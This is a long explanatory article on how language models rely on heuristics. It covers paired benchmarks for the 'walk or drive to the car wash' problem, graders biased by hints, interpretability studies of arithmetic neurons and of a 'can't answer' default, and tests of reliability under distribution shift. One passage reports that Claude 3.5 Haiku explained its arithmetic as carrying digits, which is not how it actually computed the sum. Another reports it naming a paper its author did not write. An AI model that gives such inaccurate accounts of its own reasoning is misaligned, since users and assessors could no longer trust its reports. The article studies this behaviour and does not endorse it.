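| | *p*<sub>A</sub> | *p*<sub>R</sub> | Selectivity | Paired accuracy | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always drives | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
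| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

A model that always chooses to drive gets a perfect one-sided score even if it ignores the constraint. GPT-5.4 has an over-activation of 0.31 and an under-activation of 0.08, and half the difference is about 0.11. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, so it had the best one-sided score of the ten models. But it applied absent constraints in 18% of trials and came fourth on paired accuracy. DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth to second, and GPT-5.4 fell from seventh to ninth.

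All ten models over-activated more than they under-activated, so one-sided accuracy overstated their performance, by between 0.04 and 0.11. The order at the top is less certain. The 95% intervals for selectivity overlap for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came first (0.82 to 0.92), and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.74 to 0.89), so a different set of 100 questions could have changed their order.

Paired accuracy also gives the two errors equal weight, though one is often worse than the other. Driving 50 metres for a gift card wastes a little fuel, but walking to the car wash means the car doesn't get washed. Someone choosing a model for practical advice might reasonably prefer one that over-activates, so it helps to look at *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>R</sub> separately. Selectivity also doesn't measure how often the model would be right in use, because that depends on how common each kind of question is as well.

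### Which constraints the models missed

Li and colleagues sorted the constraints into five families. The car-wash problem belongs to the presence family, in which an object has to be at the destination. In the other four, the method can't do the job (carrying a sofa on foot), a precondition fails (driving on a flat tyre), the place doesn't offer the service, or a required step or time window is missing.

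Over-activation was about equally common in all five families, but under-activation occurred mostly in the presence family. Across the ten models, *p*<sub>A</sub> was 0.73 for presence and between 0.92 and 1.00 for the other four families. GPT-5.4 scored 0.92 overall, choosing correctly in every sample on 84 scenarios but in only 47% of samples on the 16 presence scenarios. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on the car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

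Another pair of versions tests whether a model fails because it can't use the constraint or because it doesn't take it into account unprompted. The Explicit version adds a clause that states the missing fact, for example that a couch is far too heavy to carry. A control version adds an irrelevant clause of the same length in the same place, about the couch's grey cover. (The red-is-red test on GPT-4 lacked such a closely matched control.) The irrelevant clause made almost no difference to any model's accuracy. Compared with the control, the Explicit version raised accuracy by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B, and by at most 7 for the rest. The three models that gained most could apply a constraint once the question stated it, so much of their difficulty was in supplying it themselves.

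### Sweeping the distance

A pair of questions compares two points. With models whose weights are public, Li and colleagues could read off the exact probability of each answer, which let them vary the cue continuously and see the whole curve. They took seven such models and calculated

score = log P("walk") − log P("drive")

A score of +2.2 means "walk" is about nine times as probable as "drive", and a score of −2.4 means "drive" is about eleven times as probable as "walk". The researchers placed the car wash at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they placed a coffee shop at the same distances, since it makes sense to walk to a coffee shop when it is close and drive when it is further away.

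If the constraint settled the matter, the score for the car wash would be a flat line below zero, because no distance makes walking a way to wash the car. If the constraint were only one influence among others, the car-wash curve would look like the coffee-shop curve moved down. The results matched the second prediction in all seven models. Four of them show the range:

| Model | Score at 10 m, coffee shop | Score at 10 m, car wash | First distance favouring "drive", coffee shop | First distance favouring "drive", car wash |
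|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | none up to 100 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

The constraint had an effect. Qwen3-32B favoured driving to the car wash from 2 kilometres upward, compared with 5 kilometres for the coffee shop. But at 10 metres, the preference for walking outweighed the constraint. Six of the seven models failed the 100-metre question in all six wordings.

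GPT-OSS-120B got all six right, and someone who had asked only that question would have credited it with noticing the constraint. But its curve still falls with distance. It answered correctly because it hardly preferred walking even for a coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift away from walking was enough. Its results on a broader set of questions from the same team support this reading. It could reply freely to these, and it was right on only 31.7% of the ones about presence, the second-worst result of 14 models.

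Li and colleagues report that the two curves correlate at 0.80 or more in every model and in two further scenarios, a petrol station and a tyre shop. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two curves that fall with distance will correlate. The downward shift is also only roughly constant. For Qwen3-4B, it averages 10.1 but is 13.9 at 10 metres. The car-wash curve itself is better evidence, because it falls with distance even though the right answer is always the same.

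The sweep measures the model's first response. The researchers read the probabilities right after a fixed marker for the final answer, before the model could write any reasoning. That suits a study of defaults, but a model may answer differently after working through the problem.

A model can also answer correctly throughout a sweep while the cue still influences it. When Li and colleagues varied the price of a cheap shop that couldn't provide the service, five of six models chose correctly at every price, yet their curves still followed the price. The constraint's effect happened to be large enough to outweigh the price across the tested range. Two further sweeps couldn't show what the constraint changed because the comparison curve never crossed from one answer to the other.

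The team also hid parts of the question by replacing them with other text. Changing the distance moved every model towards driving, while changing the errand had smaller and less consistent effects. How much more the distance mattered depended on the replacement text. For Qwen3-32B, it mattered about six times as much as the errand when the team substituted a vaguer phrase, and about 29 times as much with a contradictory one. The team treated these results only as a rough ranking.

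### Building pairs that differ in one fact

Minimal pairs are hard to write. Li and colleagues' first benchmark, HOB, had 141 rewrites meant to remove the constraint. In one family, the original mentions washing a car before a road trip, and the rewrite mentions picking up a gift card from the counter for a friend's birthday. A model's answer could change because of the friend, the birthday or the extra length, rather than the missing constraint. Originals and rewrites differed by ten words on average, and when the team audited 100 pairs, only four met the standard they later adopted.

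In the second benchmark, CORE-100, the two versions could differ by at most two words in length, and the goal, the question and the answer options had to be the same in both. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" replaces an object that needs a vehicle with one a person can carry.

People then checked whether each edit reversed the answer. Five raters judged each version, and no rater saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. At least four of the five had to agree on the better action, and two auditors had to agree that only the intended fact had changed. Of 141 candidates, 100 passed. Some of the rejected ones depended on disputable facts, such as whether household bleach is suitable for a swimming pool or whether a jeweller will replace a watch battery. On questions like these, a model's answer may be marked wrong even though it rests on a reasonable assumption.

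The human score in the table above is optimistic because it comes from the same ratings used to choose the questions. The four-out-of-five rule guarantees that raters chose the constraint-heavy action at least 80% of the time in every Active version and at most 20% of the time in every Removed one, so their selectivity could not have been below 0.6. A fair comparison would need new raters.

Each model answered each version seven times because its output can vary between attempts, but the answers varied little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right in at least five of seven attempts on 89.8% of the items, and it was right in all seven on those same items. When a model is this consistent, repeating a question adds almost no information, so an assessor with a limited budget would learn more by adding scenarios. The order of the two options also varied across scenarios, so a model that tended to choose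 the first option would not appear to favor driving.

Finally, the team preregistered its main comparisons and code before collecting the results. This matters because researchers running a benchmark have many chances to drop awkward items or pick the comparison that came out well. The team did change some rules along the way. It lowered the minimum score for how natural a text sounded from 4 to 3 out of 5, because otherwise every scenario that met the other criteria would have failed. But it logged the change and based it only on the human ratings. Seventeen scenarios from an earlier pilot were also in the final set, and leaving them out did not reverse the overstatement for any model.

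### Graders that know the constraint

CORE-100 questions have two options, A and B, so a simple program can read the answers. Free-form answers need a grader, often another language model, and developers commonly tell the grader what each question is testing. To check how this affects paired questions, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 use two sets of instructions to grade 480 answers with known correct grades.

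When its instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the response, the grader was right on all 480 responses. When the instructions also described the hidden constraint, it was still right on all 360 responses from versions where the constraint applied. In the Removed versions, where the constraint did not apply, 96 of the 120 responses were correct, but the grader applied the constraint anyway and marked 95 of those 96 as wrong. An assessor relying on these grades would have put over-activation at about 99% instead of the true 20%, and would have concluded that the models had almost no selectivity.

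### Prompts whose gains vanish

A prompt that makes a model more cautious everywhere will raise its score on the Active questions but make it do worse on the others, which a test of the Active questions alone would miss. The change in selectivity includes both effects, because it is the change in *p*<sub>A</sub> minus the change in *p*<sub>R</sub>. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models. One asked the model to think step by step, one to list the conditions that the goal requires, and one to break the goal into its separate steps or resources. Only one of the twelve combinations gave a statistically reliable improvement. Breaking down the goal raised the selectivity of DeepSeek R1, which was already among the best models, by 0.04.

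A fourth prompt, which nearly revealed what the questions were testing, told the model to imagine that the most prominent place or resource in the question was unavailable and to check whether its answer would still work. DeepSeek R1's over-activation rose by 0.31, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. A test with only Active questions would have missed this harm, because the model's accuracy on them barely changed.

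Asking GPT-5.4 to list conditions raised its pass rate over all 500 prompts in the first benchmark from 65.8% to 74.8%, with an item counted as passed only if all ten attempts were correct. On CORE-100, the same prompt left its Active accuracy almost unchanged and raised over-activation by 0.05. Over-activation doesn't explain the whole discrepancy, because GPT-5.4 had improved on both kinds of question in the first benchmark. The two benchmarks also differ in format, scoring and the quality of their pairs, and Li and colleagues do not attribute the disagreement to any one of these.

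Llama 4 Scout is a clearer case. Its pass rate over all questions rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, but on questions where the constraint applied, it fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The overall gain came from the questions without a constraint, where the rate roughly doubled. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would have adopted a prompt that made the model worse on the questions it was meant to help with.

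### Testing newer models

Li and colleagues collected their CORE-100 answers in July 2026, and their figures for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 can't be used to predict how the newer models released since then would do. The original question is a poor test of those models because it has been public since February, and a model may have learned the answer from discussions of it. Pairing offers some protection, since a model that has only memorised "drive" will probably also answer "drive" when asked about buying the gift card. New pairs about other errands would offer more protection.

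Li and colleagues left reasoning effort at each provider's default, so running the same pairs at several effort levels would also be useful. If more effort eliminated under-activation on presence questions but not over-activation, the two errors would need different remedies.

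## Looking inside the model for the heuristic

A minimal pair can show that a cue changes a model's answer, but two models can pass the same behavioural test using different computations. For example, one program might add by carrying digits, while another looks up the answer in a table that covers numbers up to 300. They agree within the table, but only the first can add 301 and 5. Anyone who read the code would know this without testing a larger number. Researchers try to learn the same kind of thing about networks by finding the internal parts that produce an answer and working out what each part responds to.

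### Overwriting part of a computation

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and neurons, which work on the information at one position. A neuron's activation is the number it produces for a given input. A probe can show that activations contain certain information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers intervene on the activations.

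Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used an intervention called activation patching to study how four open models do arithmetic. With the problem "226 − 68 =", it works like this:

1. Run the model on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and store its activations.
2. Run it on "226 − 68 =", but overwrite the output of one component with the stored value.
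3. Measure whether 158 has become less probable and 38 more probable.

If the probabilities shift, the answer depends on something that component carries. Repeating this for every component gives a map of the parts the answer depends on, which researchers call a circuit.

In Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers, only six attention heads mattered for each of addition, subtraction and division, and only 20 for multiplication. The most general of these heads copied the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the text. Neurons in the second half of the network then computed the answer there, and a probe could extract it reliably only from layer 16 onward.

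To check the circuit, the researchers replaced the activations of every component outside it with their averages. On a scale from 0 (every component averaged) to 1 (the intact model), the circuit scored 0.96. The score is based on how strong the right answer is relative to the strongest candidate, so 0.96 doesn't mean the circuit solved 96% of the problems. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for a high score.

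### Rules in single neurons

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each important neuron's activation for every pair of numbers up to 300. Many of the plots showed simple patterns:

- **Ranges:** one neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180.
- **Remainders:** another responds to subtractions whose result is divisible by 8.
- **Digits:** an addition neuron responds to results with a 6 in the tens place.
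- **Equal numbers:** a subtraction neuron responds when both numbers are the same, and raises the score of 0.

Some neurons directly raise the scores of the answers that fit their pattern. Others respond to only one of the two numbers and pass information to later layers.

A program then matched a neuron to a rule if the rule covered at least 60% of the problems the neuron responded to most strongly. It found a rule for 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation. The researchers had drawn up the list of rules by looking at the plots, and they acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model.

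None of these rules can solve a subtraction alone. Suppose the problem is 226 − 68, and three rules each add one point to every answer that fits them. The range rule is the real one from layer 24, and the other two are invented examples of types that the researchers found. The first invented rule uses the last digits of 226 and 68 to work out that the answer ends in 8. The second uses their remainders after division by 3, which are 1 and 2, to work out that the answer leaves a remainder of 2.

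| Candidate answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 when divided by 3 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **158** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 188 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only 158 fits all three rules. Removing the remainder rule would leave it tied with 168 and 178, and removing the range rule instead would leave it tied with every number that fits the other two, such as 188. A real model has many more rules, so it can still give the right answer when one is removed.

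A commercial model seems to add in a similar way. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. One path produced an estimate near 92, another computed from the 6 and the 9 that the sum ended in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, as taught in school. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without them. An assessor therefore can't find out which heuristic a model uses just by asking it.

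### Switching neurons off

If the rules produce the answers, removing a rule should mainly harm the problems it covers. Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one rule to zero and tested the model on problems it had previously solved. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the rule, and generally fell less on other problems. It did not fall further because other rules still supported the right answer and some neurons did not respond to every problem that fit their rule.

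In another test, the researchers took a single problem, identified the rules it fits, and switched off the neurons for those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons for other rules. This comparison matters because switching off enough neurons of any kind will damage a model.

The researchers also compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, so a shortage of rules did not explain the errors. But those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support. In the example above, this would be like the range neuron responding too weakly to 226 − 68.

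To see how the rules form, the researchers examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from training steps 23,000 to 143,000. The first of these was the earliest copy with good arithmetic performance by their standard. The final set of rules built up gradually. On average, neurons that kept their rule until the end of training accounted for 79% of the rules' total contribution in a copy. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every stage, so there was no sign that the rules had replaced a different method. Training seems to have refined an early solution, although the copies cannot show what happened before step 23,000.

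### The same problem in digits, words and code

If a model used separate neurons for "226 − 68 =" and for a story about spending 68 of 226 coins, we could infer little about one from evidence about the other. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether three Llama models use the same neurons for problems written as digits, word problems and Python code. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and looked for ones that ranked highly in all three formats.

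The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. For addition and subtraction, keeping only the shared neurons in the later layers preserved nearly all of the model's performance once the shared set was large enough. Performance quickly collapsed as the researchers removed the shared neurons, while removing random neurons had little effect. They left the attention heads and earlier layers intact in both tests.

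Although the formats shared neurons, Llama-3-8B solved 96.9% of multiplication problems in code but only 75.4% in digits and 65.3% in words. Naganna and colleagues took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

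They conclude that most failures come from different activations in a shared circuit, not from different circuits. The transfer supports this only for the last stage of the computation. These neurons produce the answer, so copying their activations may just copy the answer from the successful run. The error could have occurred earlier, for example when the model extracted the numbers from the story.

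On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had identical sets of rule types in all three formats, although the sets overlapped substantially, so someone who has tested a model's arithmetic in code still has to test it in words.

### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

A model asked which of two lengths is greater could convert both to the same unit, or it could compare the numbers and the units separately and then combine the results. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tested which description better fits seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models.

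Using logarithms to base 10, the correct answer depends on the sign of

margin = (log of left number − log of right number) + (log of left unit − log of right unit)

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the number difference is +1.96 and the unit difference is −2, so the margin is −0.04 and the right-hand length is greater. The two differences point to opposite answers and almost cancel out. Models did worst on close comparisons like this. In one set of results, accuracy was 100% when one quantity was 10 to 100 times the other, but only 75–79% when they differed by a factor of less than about 1.6.

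The researchers then tried to predict how strongly a model would prefer the left-hand answer, using simple formulas that were each based on different information. The table shows how much of the variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences each formula explained on new comparisons of metric lengths.

| Information in the formula | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The true margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
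| Each length in a common unit, in coarse steps | 0.713 | 0.027 |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

The last formula contains no exact sizes, yet it predicted the model's behaviour much better on close comparisons. Its advantage across all comparisons came partly from the shape of the formulas. When the researchers passed each input through an S-shaped curve, the true margin predicted behaviour best overall but still did poorly on close comparisons.

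Prediction alone can't show that a model uses these differences internally. A variable such as the number difference may also be spread over many neurons, so overwriting one neuron would not isolate it. Sasaki and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for combinations of activations that behave like a single variable. DAS leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the combinations until swapping their values between runs changes the model's answers as a hypothesis predicts.

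For example, the model might be comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m. The researchers could copy in the number difference from "9 m or 3 m" and the unit difference from "5 km or 20 m". Both differences now favour the left-hand length, so if the hypothesis is right and DAS has found the two variables, the model should answer "110 cm", even though the prompt has not changed.

When every hypothesis was tested on the same cases, the model's answer matched the prediction 89.1% of the time for number and unit differences, 80.8% for two lengths in a common unit, and 77.7% for the four separate numbers and units. Guessing would give 50%, so the common-unit hypothesis was also partly right about the model.

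These swaps are evidence that the model divides the task in a particular way, but not that it uses a crude heuristic. The researchers computed the predicted answers by adding the exact number and unit differences, and a model that did this would never make a mistake. The evidence for a crude heuristic comes from the errors on close comparisons and from the formula that used only directions. Sasaki and colleagues do not rule out exact computation alongside the heuristic. They studied short answers, whereas in a sample output, a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B converted a close pair to the same unit and got it right.

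### A default of declining to answer

Lindsey and colleagues found a heuristic in Claude 3.5 Haiku that affects whether the model answers. They built a more readable approximation of the model from 30 million "features", units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They traced how these features influenced one another on a given prompt, then tested what they had traced by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

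A group of "can't answer" features became active by default when the model received a question in chat format. An unfamiliar name strengthened these features. A familiar name activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features. The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named a sport, in some cases chess.

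The cue here is a familiar name, and the core feature is whether the model has the requested fact. The two usually occur together, since a model that has learned a name from many texts has usually learned facts about the person as well. Only the cue was present when the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named a famous paper on image classification that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The name had switched off the default of declining, and the model made a plausible guess because it had no matching fact. An assessor could test other models for the same failure by asking for obscure facts about famous people.

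The default probably came from fine-tuning. Without the chat format, the model completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball", which is a reasonable way to continue a text but not to answer a question.

The circuit is incomplete, however. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and many interventions worked only at strengths far above the features' normal activity. The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published examples are successes. According to Anthropic, tracing even a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work.

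### Interventions that create the effect they find

Overwriting an activation can put a model into a state that no ordinary text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a geometric example. Suppose that a model's natural states all lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre.

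Grant and colleagues found such departures with several common methods, including DAS. They are harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But an unnatural state can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. If that pathway produces the predicted answer, the experiment seems to confirm a mechanism that plays no part in the model's ordinary behaviour.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured this risk by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to see which interventions depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", most successes of DAS trained on the altered models came mainly through planted pathways (81–100%, for pathways visible in single neurons). Two common measures of how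 far the overwritten activations were from natural ones were worse than guessing at identifying the false successes on this task.

A better check was to keep later neurons within their normal ranges and see whether the answer stayed the same. This worked well when single neurons left those ranges, but not reliably when each neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual. The check flagged at most 0.8% of successful interventions in unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models. In Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% of successful interventions on a grammar task, but only with a version of DAS that was barred from using the directions that normally carry the information.

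That percentage does not apply to the quantity study, which used ordinary DAS on other models. Sasaki and colleagues showed that random combinations of activations performed at chance, but this does not rule out a hidden pathway, because DAS needs training to find one. Their prediction results avoid this problem because they came from unmodified runs.

### Accurate and inaccurate sets of heuristics

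Finding that a model uses heuristics does not show that it is unreliable. Nikankin and colleagues found the same kind of mechanism in models with very different accuracy on numbers up to 300:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |

The division scores overstate the weaker model's ability, because the answer to half of the problems is 0. For someone who only needs to add numbers in this range, the rules in Llama3-8B may be good enough. The mechanism is a reason to test larger numbers separately, since a rule for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a result of 40,000. But knowing the mechanism doesn't give the error rate on those larger numbers.

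A model can also use a heuristic alongside the full computation, so finding only the heuristic can lead a researcher to underestimate the model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues found both a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" and a longer path that went through Texas. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento", which shows that the longer path affected the output.

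Most of the detailed evidence comes from open models and from questions with very short answers. The arithmetic studies located the important neurons using only problems that the models solved, and they used models that store a multi-digit number as one token. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that read digits separately might work differently. Reasoning models are even harder to study because they can spread a calculation over thousands of tokens. Outside assessors usually can't run these experiments on closed models and have to rely on the models' behaviour.

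## Measuring reliability across distributions

Measuring a heuristic's error rate requires counting its errors on cases with known answers. How well that rate applies in use depends on how similar those cases are to the ones the model encounters there.

### Three ways that cases can change

A model that sorts bird photographs can meet three kinds of shift:

- **The mix of subgroups.** More gulls and fewer sparrows visit the reserve, but each species still appears on its usual background.
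- **The link between cue and label.** Ducks start resting on grass, so the background no longer indicates the bird as well as it did.
- **The kind of input.** Snow falls, or the warden installs a night camera, and the photographs look like nothing in the training set.

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar division. It separates imbalance between labels from imbalance between other attributes, which gives four basic types of shift, and notes that real datasets often combine several. It classifies Waterbirds as having every type except attributes that never occur in training.

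The distinction matters because only some shifts require a new test. If an assessor groups cases by both label and cue (waterbird on water, waterbird on land and so on), then

accuracy on a new mix = sum over groups of (group's share of the new mix × accuracy on that group)

An increase in gulls or in ducks on grass changes the shares in this formula. An assessor who has already measured accuracy on each group can calculate the new overall accuracy without retesting the model, provided that the cases within each group stay the same. Those cases may change, as the mix of species did in the smallest Waterbirds group. Snow adds a group on which nobody has measured accuracy, so someone has to collect and label photographs of birds in snow.

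### Averages and worst-group accuracy

Suppose, with invented figures, that the background matches the bird in 95% of photographs, where a network is right 98% of the time. In the other 5% it is right 40% of the time. Its average accuracy is

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 40% = 95.1%

At a site where the two groups are equally common, the same network scores

0.50 × 98% + 0.50 × 40% = 69%

The network's accuracy on each group hasn't changed. The first average looked good because the weak group hardly counted.

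Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, here 40%. Sagawa and colleagues use the fact that a weighted average cannot be lower than its lowest component. Accuracy on any mix of these groups will therefore be at least 40%.

*Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports all three figures for networks with standard training. On Waterbirds, accuracy was 98.1% when the groups had the same shares as in training, 88.1% when they had equal shares, and 70.7% on the worst group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which sex is a misleading cue for blond hair, the figures were 95.3%, 81.2% and 44.9%. Worst-group accuracy is a pessimistic estimate for someone who roughly knows the mix of groups. On Waterbirds, the lowest possible accuracy was 84.3% when the mix could move only slightly away from equal shares, and 76.7% when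 it could move further.

A model with higher worst-group accuracy can also have lower precision, meaning that a smaller share of its "waterbird" answers are right. In another invented example, a test set has 950 landbirds and 50 waterbirds. One model identifies 20 of the waterbirds and mislabels 10 landbirds as waterbirds. A second model identifies 45 waterbirds but mislabels 95 landbirds. If the groups are the two kinds of bird, worst-group accuracy is 40% for the first model and 90% for the second, but precision is 67% for the first and 32% for the second. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models on 12 datasets and concluded that worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision trade off in this way. A warden who acts on every "waterbird" answer therefore needs both figures.

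Often nobody has recorded which group each example belongs to. The same researchers found that choosing between models by their lowest accuracy on any one label, which requires no group records, worked surprisingly well in that situation.

### How many cases a test needs

If a model fails on a share *p* of cases, the probability that it passes all *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% failure rate and 300 trials, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A run of 300 successes is therefore good evidence, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the failure rate is below about 1%.

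This bound covers only the distribution that the trials came from. If 5% of cases belong to a difficult group, a random sample of 300 will contain about 15 of them. Success on all 15 shows only that the failure rate on that group is below about 18%. Lowering that bound to 1% requires about 300 cases from the group itself. The trials must also be independent, and 300 rewordings of one question about a car wash are much closer to one trial than to 300.

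Small groups also make it harder for developers to choose the best model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared settings for several correction methods by their average accuracy over groups, using held-out data with few examples of the rare groups. The chosen models did significantly worse on the test data. Some drop was expected, because the highest of several noisy scores is likely to be high partly by chance. But on one version of CelebA, because the sample was small, the researchers also selected a model that generalised less well than another they had already trained.

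### Test sets that share the training set's shortcuts

Many developers test a model on a dataset from another source and treat a good score as evidence that the model doesn't depend on shortcuts. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) checks this assumption for models that answer a question by selecting a phrase from a passage.

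One study ranked ten models trained on the question-answering dataset SQuAD by their scores on five other question-answering datasets. It then ranked the same models by how much they relied on five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words that also appear in the question. To measure reliance on a shortcut, the study split SQuAD's validation questions by whether the shortcut would work, and calculated the relative drop in accuracy on the questions where it would not.

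The Kendall correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when they put every pair of models in the same order, 0 when they agree on half of the pairs and −1 when they disagree on every pair. For the last column of the table, the researchers ran a follow-up experiment. They trained one kind of model, RoBERTa-Large, on each dataset and measured its average reliance on the same shortcuts.

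| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking | Accuracy drop after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (ordinary test) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Ranking models by their TriviaQA performance and by their reliance on shortcuts put about 90% of pairs of models in the same order. For NaturalQuestions, the figure was about 55%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. T5-Large ranked first on both NaturalQuestions and NewsQA, but its accuracy dropped by 4.65% on average when the shortcuts failed, compared with 3.61% for the model that relied on them least.

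With only ten models, the gap between 0.81 and 0.70 amounts to two or three pairs of models, so TriviaQA's lead over the ordinary test is uncertain. The ordinary test may also have had an advantage, because the researchers measured shortcut reliance on the same SQuAD questions. These limitations are less likely to account for the low figures for SearchQA and NaturalQuestions.

An outside test can miss a shortcut if it contains the same one. When the right phrase is usually close to the question's words in both datasets, a model's reliance on closeness won't lower its score on the second. The follow-up experiment supports this, since models trained on each dataset learned some of the shortcuts found in SQuAD. But shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, because models learned them almost five times as strongly from TriviaQA as from SQuAD, and TriviaQA still gave the best ranking. Štefánik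 and colleagues suspect that the two poor tests mainly measured how well a model handles their unusual formats, such as the markers that separate parts of a passage in SearchQA.

The researchers could check only shortcuts that others had already documented. An assessor should find out how often the suspected cue points to the wrong answer in a test set before relying on a model's score on that set.

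### Equally good models that diverge

The models in that comparison differed in design and size, but models can also behave differently when only their random seed differs, which sets details such as the starting parameters. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

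"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports on 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary test pictures they averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones, which is unsurprising because the differences in ordinary accuracy were about as large as chance alone would produce.

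The same thing happened with a medical model that detects eye disease caused by diabetes. Researchers repeated its fine-tuning with ten seeds and tested the resulting models on photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data. Performance varied more on these photographs than on the standard test, and the smaller number of photographs from the new camera didn't easily explain the difference. A similar test of a skin classifier gave weaker evidence, because performance varied more than chance would readily explain on only one of the four skin types tested.

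Seeds can even determine whether a model picks up a particular shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. All the models identified whom a pronoun referred to with 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy, but they varied widely in how strongly they linked occupations to men or women.

Training a model several times with the same data and settings can help identify the cause of a failure. If a shortcut improves accuracy on the training distribution, training favours it, and every copy should show much the same weakness. If several rules do equally well on that distribution, the copies should differ, and a developer can use a further test to choose among them. In both cases, a measured error rate applies only to the copy that was tested, so a developer who retrains the model has to measure again, even with the same data and settings.

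### Accuracy before and after a shift

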